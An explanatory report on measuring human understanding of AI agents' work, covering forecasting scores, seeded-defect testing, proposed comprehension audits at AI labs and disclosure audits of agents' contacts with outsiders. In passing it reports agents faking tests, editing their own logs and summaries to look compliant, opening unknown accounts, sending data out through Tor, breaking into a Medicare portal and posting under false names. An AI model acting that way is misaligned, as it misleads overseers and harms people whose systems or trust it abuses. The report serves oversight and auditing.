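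The squares add up to 0.58, so his score is 0.58 ÷ 4 = 0.145. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who said 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Most of his score comes from the mistake that matters most to the postdoc.

Scoring predictions by squared error rewards people for reporting the probability they believe. If a person thinks an event is 70 per cent likely and says 0.7, their expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 1 to sound certain, it rises to 0.30.

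The colleague can still get a good score without understanding much if the questions are easy. Suppose the agent does the usual thing nine times in ten. Anyone who knows this and says 0.9 every time will average 0.09, which beats the colleague's 0.145. The examiner should therefore compare his score with that of someone who knows only the overall rate, and include tasks where she expects the agent to do something unusual. She also needs far more than four questions, and should keep them secret so that he can't run the agent on them beforehand and copy down what it did.

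A poor score may be due to the agent rather than the person. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* argues that people form accurate predictive models of an algorithm only when it meets three conditions, one of which is that it aligns with concepts they can understand and replicate. An agent based on a large language model may not meet this condition in unfamiliar situations. If nobody in the laboratory can predict the agent better than someone who knows only the overall rate, the laboratory has a reason to give it fewer permissions.

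### Finding seeded defects

A *seeded defect* is a known fault placed in a reviewer's workload to measure how often the reviewer finds faults. Teachers use the same idea. Engelhardt has given students simulations with a subtle error, such as a force with the wrong sign, and graded their diagnosis.

This test comes closest to what the postdoc cares about, which is whether her colleague would have noticed a mistake in her results. But it measures checking more directly than understanding. The colleague might run the right test without following the code, or understand the code well but be too rushed to check it.

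A reviewer can find every seeded defect by rejecting everything, so the sound outputs have to count too. Suppose a reviewer sees 40 outputs, of which 10 have seeded defects:

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Sound outputs | 3 | 27 | 30 |

She judged 4 + 27 = 31 of the 40 correctly, an accuracy of 77.5 per cent. That is only slightly better than the 75 per cent (30 out of 40) she would have scored by approving everything without opening a file.

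Her *hit rate* and *false-alarm rate* are more useful. The hit rate is the share of defective outputs that she rejected, 4/10 = 0.40. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that she rejected, 3/30 = 0.10. The two rates are equal, on average, for someone who ignores the content, whether they approve everything, reject everything or toss a coin.

Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"). They imagine that each output gives the reviewer a certain feeling of suspicion, that she rejects an output when the feeling passes some threshold, and that these feelings follow a bell curve. Defective outputs have a curve of the same width, but with a higher average. The measure d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

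d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For this reviewer, z(0.40) is about −0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′ is about 1.03. A reviewer who can't tell defective outputs from sound ones has a d′ of 0. With a d′ of 1.03, this reviewer would find the defective output more suspicious about 77 per cent of the time if she compared it with a sound one.

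So she has some ability to tell defective outputs from sound ones, but she approves most outputs. If she lowered her threshold, with the same d′, she could catch about seven of the ten defects, but she would also reject about nine of the 30 sound outputs. Her accuracy would fall to about 70 per cent, below that of someone who approves everything, so a laboratory that paid her by accuracy would be rewarding her for missing defects. The laboratory should prefer the lower threshold where a defect could ruin a year of experiments and a false alarm wastes ten minutes.

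Ten defects are too few to say much about one person, however. If she catches 4 out of 10, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 12 to 74 per cent. Someone who rejected seven of the 40 outputs at random would catch four or more of the defects about one time in 20, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. If she caught 40 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 30 to 50 per cent, but few reviewers have time for a test that long.

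The result also depends on which faults the tester plants, as the range from 8 to 75 per cent in *Looks Fine to Me* shows. Reviewers may learn what the planted faults look like and search only for those. They may also try harder because they expect a test. One participant in that experiment suspected a trap after seeing the first round's results and checked more thoroughly in the second. A laboratory can reduce these problems by basing the faults on its agents' real mistakes and spreading them over months of ordinary work. It should also make sure no planted fault ends up in a published result.

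Timing may matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a tester who plants a defect just after an obvious failure will find the reviewer more alert than usual.

### Naming the principal, permissions and limits

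The postdoc can't review the agent's code and has no reason to predict its behaviour in detail. Before she sends her files, she needs to know whom it works for, what it can open and send, and what nobody has tested. Holt can find out by asking her to answer in her own words:

- Who could end up with a copy of your data?
- What might they do with it that you would not like?
- If you send a link to your group's shared folder, what can the agent open?

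If the postdoc says that only the consultancy will see the data, Holt should treat the answer as a sign that her notice was unclear, explain it again and ask again.

Holt is also the person most likely to game this test, because she wants the files. If she asks, "You do realise that Y Pharma may use the results, don't you?", the postdoc will almost always say yes. Questions that can't be answered with yes or no are harder to abuse, and a written record of the postdoc's answers lets someone else check them later.

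Staff who run agents could pass a test by reciting a line memorised from a settings page, such as "it can read files, run code and send emails". The examiner learns more by describing a situation, such as a stranger writing to the agent to ask for last week's emails, and asking what the agent will do. She should check answers about permissions against the agent's settings, since the operator's description may be out of date. When an ability is untested, the right answer may be "nobody knows", which should in that case earn full marks.

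People often misjudge an agent's limits when they first use it. In the experiments in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some first-time users believed they had to break a task into steps and give the agent one at a time. Another thought the agent needed source material to make slides, and found that it did all the research itself. That user was pleasantly surprised, but the postdoc would be less pleased if she shared a whole folder, expecting the agent to read one file, and it read the others too.

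Experienced users also have blind spots. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what their users expect, such as exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users about these failures, the users rated the most severe ones as the hardest to notice. Those who had not encountered a particular failure thought it less noticeable than those who had.

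These are opinions about noticing failures and do not show which ones the users would have caught. Mittal and colleagues also found that people often did not remember failures they had experienced until they saw concrete examples. An examiner who asks "What could go wrong?" will therefore get a short list and may underestimate what the person knows. The examiner should instead describe particular failures and ask how the person would find out about each.

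### When a track record can replace understanding

Most scientists use statistical software, microscopes and search engines without understanding how they work, and this usually causes no harm. It can seem unfair to demand more understanding from someone who uses an agent.

Engelhardt agrees that people can trust a standard mathematical library without reading its source code, because its algorithms are public and millions of users have had decades to find its errors. A simulation that an agent has just written has had only one user, and its errors may go unnoticed because an incorrect result gives just as smooth a graph as a correct one. He considers delegation safe if and only if the person who delegates can still validate the output.

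He contrasts a simulation with the dashboard that an AI tool built for him, which he could tell was correct by using it. Someone who asks an agent to book meeting rooms can also tell whether the bookings are correct by using the rooms. A wrong booking is noticed within days and does little harm, so the person can reasonably stop checking after a few dozen successful bookings. A mistake in the postdoc's sequence analysis might go unnoticed for years.

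An outside check can also replace understanding. Ding and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs that software such as Lean verifies, where a sound verifier determines correctness, whatever the model's output says. A mathematician can then accept a proof she has not followed, though she still has to read the statement to check that it is the theorem she wanted. Asking the agent to check itself is a much weaker test. Engelhardt notes that two runs of the same model share its biases, so their agreement is poor evidence.

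Without such a check, the user has to rely on past results, which are often weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the colleague's laboratory has used its agent for 100 similar analyses and found no faults. Even if the laboratory would have noticed every fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the laboratory would need about 3,000 analyses without a fault.

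If the laboratory's reviewer notices only 40 per cent of faults, like the reviewer with the 40 outputs, the agent could have a fault rate of about 7 per cent even if 100 analyses looked clean. If her real hit rate is 12 per cent, the bottom of its interval, the fault rate could be about 24 per cent. A laboratory that has never measured how well it finds faults therefore can't say how good its agent's record is.

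A track record, like a test score, may no longer apply once the operator changes the agent's model or tools, or moves the agent from work on bacteria to work on patient records. Ordinary software changes too, but its makers usually publish version numbers and lists of changes, and users can often keep the old version.

A track record can replace understanding when the agent and the kind of task have stayed the same, the user would have noticed failures, and there are enough past cases given how much harm a failure could do. It is evidence only of what the agent can do. The postdoc could not learn from ten thousand correct analyses that Dana Reeve works for a drug company, or what the company plans to do with her sequences.

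## Comprehension audits in AI laboratories

A *comprehension audit* is an independent check of whether the people responsible for AI-produced work understand it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) proposed such audits for leading AI companies in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Under the proposal, a company whose staff can't explain a piece of work has to stop building on it until they can. An examiner could ask the postdoc's colleague similar questions about his laboratory's agent, but there would be no consequences if he couldn't answer.

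### Research that nobody on the team understands

AI researchers have long expected AI to one day produce work too difficult for people to check. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work will overwhelm reviewers much earlier, while an expert could still follow each piece. They quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, says he barely looks at raw code.

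Someone who hasn't read the agents' output is less likely to notice that an agent faked a test or left a program unfinished. She may also miss her own mistakes, such as leaving out of her instructions something the agent needed to know. In AI research, these errors can end up in a model, where they may be undetectable, and correcting them requires retraining it. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and some of the security incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. Rules that apply only at public release come too late to prevent such incidents.

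Relying on AI may also make people worse at checking it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Developers who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average.

### How much of the work AI now does

Most figures on AI-led research come from AI companies. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases.

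Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The share of code a model writes is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, since a person may have designed that code in detail. Anthropic's other measure is more relevant. The company says that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person need not understand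 the result to do any of this. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish how often staff intervene in agents' work, but neither publishes a measure of how well staff understand that work.

In an outside assessment published in November, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as assistants. Staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

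Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it would help others go faster. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment and was about to sell shares to the public.

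Five days after the report, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. According to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Bodkin and colleagues studied how human review has changed in 2,135 open-source repositories from organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on code in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on changes with no detected AI use. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate would have fallen to about 35 per cent,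 so they may be working as hard as before but spreading their attention over more lines. The organisations' private code may differ from these public projects.

### Choosing what to audit

The auditors would work inside the company for months. They would first learn its systems, as a new engineer does, and then follow its experiments, code changes and planned releases.

A comprehension audit covers a *contribution*, meaning a piece of work that changes what the company makes or believes and that some person or team is responsible for. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, even if agents did nearly everything.

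Auditors can afford only a limited number of audits. They might choose a contribution because it is important or new, because its department hasn't had an audit recently, or because of a warning sign, such as a team producing three times as much code with fewer review comments per line. They should also choose some at random. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is:

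1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so auditors have to rely more on warning signs. This assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognised only 60 per cent, they would need 29 audits instead of 17.

The auditors prepare by reading the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team. They may then decide that a meeting is unnecessary, unless they chose the contribution at random. If a meeting is to be held, they notify the department, which proposes who should attend. The auditors check the proposed names against the project's history and can call other people who had a material role.

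### Answering without AI

The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors can use software, including AI, to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. If they learned something only after accepting the work, they have to say so, because the audit concerns what they understood at the time.

How deeply the contributors must understand their work depends on the subject. Between them, they need a thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves and how they carried out the work, and good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. They do not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what experts in the field generally know. No single person has to answer everything, as long as someone present can answer each important question.

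Suppose two researchers want their company's next model to be better at science, so they ask agents to find a better selection of web pages for training it. In 400 runs, the agents write filters, train small models on the pages each filter keeps, and test the models on science questions. The agents recommend one filter, which raises the score by four points. The researchers read the agents' summary and accept the filter for the next large model, although neither wrote any code.

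The auditors choose this contribution because the filter will affect much of what the next model learns. In the code, they see that it favours pages resembling the test questions, so the higher score may partly reflect practice on very similar material. They plan their questions accordingly:

| Question | A passing answer | A failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the filter decide which pages to keep? | "It compares them with 2,000 examples. The agents took those from the test questions, which worried us." | "It keeps high-quality pages." Neither researcher can say how it measures quality. |
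| How did you get from 400 runs to one filter? | "Thirty runs crashed. We repeated the best five with different random seeds and chose the most consistent." | "The agents ranked them and gave us the winner." |
| How much of the four-point gain do you believe? | "About two points. That was the gain on questions the agents hadn't seen." | "All of it. The agents checked." |

"We don't know" would be an acceptable answer if the auditors asked why these pages improve the model's reasoning, but not if they asked the first question, because the researchers could have answered that one by reading the code.

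A description such as "It keeps high-quality pages" can sound reasonable until someone asks a follow-up question. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case, which Claude drafted and they edited. A team gives a good description of its system for ranking experiments and says that the system excludes any run that stops early. An auditor asks to see this in the code and finds that the system instead fills in the missing scores, so an unfinished run could rank first. Nobody on the team knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit. Before the audit, every routine measure of the team's work had looked healthy, and a colleague had reviewed every code change.

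### Pass, conditional pass or failure

One critical gap in understanding, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important part of the work, is enough to fail the audit. The auditors can give a *conditional pass*, with a deadline for closing the gap, if the gap is in a less important part or arose because someone left the company.

Mistakes of scientific judgement do not count as failures of understanding. In a second invented case, an engineer sees a strange result, repeats the test under different conditions and reports only the second result. She can describe what she did and what might have caused the strange result, but admits she can't justify excluding it. She passes, with a recommendation that the team analyse errors more rigorously.

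The aim is to keep the grade from becoming a verdict on the research's overall quality, and to avoid giving people a reason to hide problems. But this case is borderline, and another auditor might reasonably fail the engineer because she couldn't justify a decision that affected the reported result. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. They want a trial in which auditors grade separately and agree at least 90 per cent of the time.

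### What a failure stops

After a failed audit, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company pauses the release and internal use of every system that depends on it. In the example, the company could not train its next model with the filter. If it had already done so, it could not release the model or let staff use it until the researchers had closed the gap and the auditors had confirmed this. The company would therefore lose much less from an audit before the large training run than from one afterwards.

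A senior executive is responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline. A department that fails repeatedly, or whose failure affects a critical system, loses permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. A team that doesn't meet the auditors in time faces the same restrictions as a team that failed, until it meets them. The company should not discipline individual researchers or give them worse performance reviews.

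The contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. If they still disagree, they or their managers can appeal to an *audit review board*, which could be a regulator, a body that accredits auditors or an internal oversight team. The two researchers might argue that the auditors misunderstood the filter. The board would usually discuss the appeal with both sides, and could order a new audit by other auditors. Bodkin and colleagues prefer that the board rely on the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the researchers time to study. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

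The company's leaders enforce all this, and the auditors check that they do. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate, which blocks the work. A comprehension audit works as a gate only if failing it prevents the department from releasing the system. The proposed trial would be a review, because it would not oblige the company to stop anything.

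### Why outsiders should examine the staff

An audit of a model examines how the model behaves, and an audit of its code looks for faults. Either could find nothing wrong with the filter even if the researchers did not know what they were approving. A comprehension audit tests whether a team understands what it built, so a team could fail with code that works perfectly or pass with code that has a serious fault.

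Existing standards come close to covering staff comprehension but don't test it. Audits against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, check that a company has the right processes. Under another proposal for auditing AI companies, auditors can interview staff, but only to learn how those processes work. The nearest precedents are in other industries, such as the licensing exams for nuclear operators. Those exams cover machines whose principles engineers understand well, which is one reason the proposed comprehension audits would require staff to know less about a model's internal workings.

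The auditors should come from outside the company because internal ones may face pressure to approve a release. Outside auditors can also have a conflict of interest if the company pays them or can withdraw their access. A regulator could reduce this conflict by requiring the audits and not letting the company choose its auditor. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Such access would make comprehension audits easier, but neither company promised to let the evaluators test its staff.

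### Speed and competition

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. It would require roughly 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 hours from staff, not counting the work of setting up access.

These estimates leave out the largest demand on staff time, which would be understanding work that staff now accept after reading a summary. Sampling limits the number of meetings, but staff don't know which contribution the auditors will choose, so they have to understand every one. Bodkin and colleagues would welcome this effect. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

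Anthropic has already accepted some delay for safety. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The company has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A waiting period is easier to verify than understanding, but it delays well-understood work as much as work that nobody has read, whereas a failed audit would delay only the affected work.

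Even a short delay may matter in a close race. Dima (2026), citing AFP, reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Bodkin and colleagues reply that independent auditors and public reports would make it harder for a company to weaken its audits, and that its leaders have their own reasons to keep track of its research. Self-interest is weak protection, since leaders who value understanding can still skip an audit when a rival is about to release a model. Bodkin and colleagues' stronger reply is that the law should bind all competitors.

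### Rehearsed answers, weaker auditors and work too large to grasp

Staff might study the work just before the meeting or memorise an agent's explanation. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unplanned follow-up questions and the ban on AI answers to prevent this. They also hope that people will have less reason to cheat if there is no punishment. That may be optimistic, because a researcher whose failure delays a release will still have to face her colleagues.

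The auditors may know less than the people they question. The proposal requires them to be as qualified as experts in the subject, and lets them use AI to prepare as long as they can run the meeting from their own understanding. In the trial they would have about two weeks to learn the company's systems, which seems short. But they don't always need to know more than the staff. The auditor who asked where the code excluded unfinished runs only had to compare the answer with the code. A weak auditor is more likely to miss the right question and pass a team that should have failed.

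Some work may be too large for any one person to understand. The proposal partly addresses this by letting several people share the knowledge, but each could understand one part while nobody understands how the parts interact. Questions about the overall design should reveal such a gap. If nobody can answer them, the company would have to divide the work into smaller pieces or stop using it. Some researchers would rather let AI review the work without human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues oppose this until someone can show it is safe.

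A trial might find few gaps either because staff understand their work or because the audits don't detect ignorance. Bodkin and colleagues concede that their trial couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test this by including a few people who had read only the agents' summary, without telling the auditors. If those people passed, the audit would not be measuring understanding.

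### Explaining a change before merging it

Coding teams can use a lighter check by asking a person to explain an AI-written change before it is merged into the shared code. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 119 respondents (59.5 per cent) described asking for things such as a human rationale, disclosure of AI use or a clear owner before review. One respondent does not consider a mostly AI-generated change ready for review if no human can explain or maintain it.

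| | Explaining before merging | Comprehension audit |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Individual code changes | A sample of larger contributions |
| Who asks | A colleague or maintainer | An independent auditor |
| What happens without a good explanation | The change waits | Dependent releases stop |

The lighter check catches a problem earlier and needs no outside auditors. But a colleague who is busy or wants the change released may not check carefully, and the agent may have written the explanation. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' descriptions sometimes claimed changes that were not in the code. Serious mismatches affected only 1.7 per cent of submissions, but even an accurate description doesn't show that a person understands the code. The two checks could work together, since a record of what someone explained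 before merging would help an auditor establish what they knew at the time.

Some organisations have rules that make a person responsible for code but do not necessarily test whether that person can explain it. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the Linux kernel project requires a label on AI-assisted contributions and forbids AI agents from signing the developer's certification. During a 90-day "code safety reset", Amazon introduced two-person review and a formal documentation and approval step for changes to around 335 critical systems.

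No leading AI laboratory appears to have adopted either check as a condition for continuing its research. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published scheme that required such evidence of understanding. The Anthropic measures that Reuters reported on 30 November were delays and security work, with no test of what staff understand.

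## How an organisation can audit what its agents told people

A *disclosure audit* checks what an organisation's agents told the people they dealt with, and whether it was true. Even a researcher who understands all of her agent's code may still not know what it wrote to a stranger. The auditor lists the agents, recovers records of their contacts with outsiders, checks the messages in a sample of those contacts against the facts, interviews some of the recipients, corrects the record and reports what went wrong. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, but organisations that had to investigate their own agents in 2026 carried out parts of it.

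Suppose that after a year the drug company asks for such an audit of the consultancy. According to the consultancy's log, Dana Reeve and its other agents have contacted 10,000 people.

### Finding the agents and their contacts

The list of agents should give each agent's operator, its principal, its model and tools, the accounts it can use and every version of its standing instructions, with dates. If the two partners write the list from memory, they will probably leave out the agent that one of them tried for a weekend. The auditor should compare the list with records kept for other reasons, such as model developers' bills, cloud server records and expense claims. These checks will miss an agent that someone ran on their own laptop and paid for themselves, so the consultancy should let people report an unlisted agent without penalty.

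Agents can also open accounts that nobody in the organisation knows about, as the UK AI Security Institute's agent did when it opened the GitHub account miraholt31. These accounts would not appear on a list of accounts the organisation had issued, so to find them the auditor needs a record of every site the agents' machines connected to.

The next step is to recover every contact with an outsider: emails and replies, code submissions, forum posts, job listings, payments, and files that agents put on public sites. Payments are easy to overlook. If an agent pays a worker to phone a library, there is no message from the agent to the librarian, but auditors can trace the payment to the worker and ask whom she called.

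The auditor can't rely on an agent's own account of what it sent. In July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to edit their activity logs to look as if they had followed the rules, according to Santos Paulo (2026), in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased model that altered the summaries it used to continue its work; OpenAI found 27 instances. The auditor should therefore get copies of messages from the mail server, the payment company or the platform, and store them where no agent can change them. Even these records have gaps, because mail providers delete old messages, and traffic through the anonymity network Tor may show that data left a machine but not what the data contained.

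If somebody has already noticed a problem, the organisation's first task is to preserve evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* advises the response team to secure the logs, record which model versions were running, restrict access, and keep what it observed separate from its explanation. Otherwise the organisation can end up adopting the first plausible explanation as its official account.

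Outsiders sometimes have better records than the organisation. In September 2026, researchers reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A volunteer then had his own agent use the researchers' data to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that his group traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Much of this lacks independent confirmation, and the group could not link most of the new sites to a company.

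The consultancy can search more easily because it knows its agents' names and stock phrases. If it finds a forum post by Dana Reeve that isn't in the log, the log is incomplete.

### How many contacts to read

Suppose the auditor draws 60 of the 10,000 contacts at random and finds that the agent disclosed that it was an AI in all 60. This doesn't mean that it always did. If a share *p* of all contacts lacked the disclosure, the chance of drawing 60 without finding one would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

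1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, here 3/60, or 5 per cent. So the consultancy's sample could be clean even though nearly 500 people never learned that they were writing to an AI. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, the auditor would have to read about 300 contacts without finding a failure. If she found three failures among the 60, her best estimate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 14 per cent.

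A random sample can easily miss one badly behaved agent. Suppose that, out of 10,000 contacts, a single agent wrote to 50 people under a false name and every other contact was honest. A random sample of 60 contacts has about a 26 per cent chance of including any of those 50. The auditor should therefore also read some contacts from every agent, every channel and every version of the instructions, but leave these out of her estimate of the overall rate because she did not choose them at random.

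Software can read the whole log, but the auditor has to measure what it misses. Suppose an AI model flags 200 of the 10,000 contacts and people check all 200. The auditor then draws 300 of the other 9,800 at random and finds that all of them received a disclosure. Up to about 1 per cent of the 9,800, or 98 people, could still have received none.

All of this arithmetic assumes that every contact had the same chance of selection, but contacts missing from the log had no chance. Suppose the log holds 10,000 contacts, and the agents also wrote to 1,000 other people from accounts they had opened themselves, without disclosing that they were AIs. At least 1,000 of the 11,000 people contacted, or 9 per cent, then lacked the disclosure. That is well above the 5 per cent limit, but the auditor could read every logged contact without discovering it. The missing contacts are also likely to be worse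 than average, since an agent that invents a person will often open an account in that person's name.

An organisation can roughly estimate how many contacts are missing from the log by comparing it with a second list made independently. If the consultancy's general inbox holds complaints and questions from 50 people who heard from its agents, and 40 of them appear in the log, the log may cover about 80 per cent of contacts. The true total would then be around 12,500. This estimate overstates the log's coverage if the same people tend to be missing from both lists. Someone who argued with lbrandt-dev, for example, would be unlikely to appear in the inbox because they would not have known which organisation to complain to.

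### Comparing the messages with the facts

For each sampled contact, the auditor reads the whole exchange as the recipient saw it. She marks each of the four facts as disclosed, omitted, false or unclear, using records from the date of the message:

| Fact | Records to compare | A failure that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | The sending account, and any record of a person writing or editing the message | The agent disclosed it only after the recipient had sent her files |
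| Whom it acts for | Contracts and invoices | The agent named the consultancy but not the client |
| What it can do | Permission settings, tools and model version | A true statement became false when the operator added a tool |
| What it aims at | Standing instructions, and what the agent later did with the material | The stated purpose matched the instructions, but the agent did something else |

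This step fails if the operator overwrote the old settings, because the auditor can then compare a September message only with December's permissions. Auditors may also disagree about what counts as unclear, so two of them should mark some of the same messages separately and agree on a stricter definition if their marks often differ.

An auditor who already knows that an AI agent sent a message is a poor judge of whether the message made this clear to someone who didn't know, so she should interview some of the recipients. A person, not another agent, should contact them from an address they can verify, because a second strange email about the first looks like fraud. The interviewer should ask "Who did you think was writing to you?" before mentioning AI, and then tell the recipient that it was an agent.

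Many people won't reply. If 24 of the 60 do, and 18 of them understood they were dealing with an AI, the auditor can report that 75 per cent of those who replied understood. The share among all 60 could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if none of the others understood, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. People who feel foolish about being deceived may be especially reluctant to reply.

### Telling the people affected

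When an organisation finds a failure in the sample, it has to look for everyone affected by that failure. If a letter falsely called Dana Reeve a doctoral student, the consultancy should find everyone who received it, including those outside the sample. Each correction should say what was false, what the agent obtained, where that material is now, and which person will answer questions. To send these corrections, the consultancy needs contact details and a record of what each person gave it. It can't reach people who read a public post without replying, or a co-author the postdoc forwarded the email to.

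On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute's security team received an alert about data leaving through Tor, and within an hour it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. The institute then reviewed every run with automated scans and expert reading. It also had GitHub's users notified, contacted other affected parties and began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July. The institute concedes that it was not monitoring the evaluation itself and that its general security monitoring caught the behaviour. An agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer.

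The institute and GitHub also removed what the agent had left behind. Removing it protects people who might trust the fake accounts, but it can also destroy the evidence that an affected person needs to check the official version of events. An organisation should save a full copy before removing anything and let the people involved see the parts that concern them.

OpenAI took much longer to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent had been asked to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The dates below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

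| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems. |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, see the email almost 36 hours later. |
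| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it. |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short notice in August that said what it did not yet know. The agency could then have fixed the vulnerability a month earlier.

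The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also objected to how OpenAI gave notice. The email was about a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers reports of flaws the company finds in other people's software, but telling an owner about a flaw is different from telling them that you have been inside their system. The email did explain that the model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server. Even so, someone sorting a public inbox could easily have taken it for a routine tip.

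The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia searched its own logs for anything the email had left out. An affected organisation can do this only while it still has the logs, which is another reason to notify it early.

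The agency was also reluctant to publicise the breach. Its security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it unless both agreed. If the agent had reached patient records, the patients would have needed separate notice, because neither OpenAI nor the agency could be relied on to make the breach public.

### Reporting failures

An organisation may tell nobody about an incident because it has classed it as too minor to report. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki posts and chose not to disclose them. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. By that standard, OpenAI would not have to report an agent that signed its letters with a false name, because the agent did not breach security.

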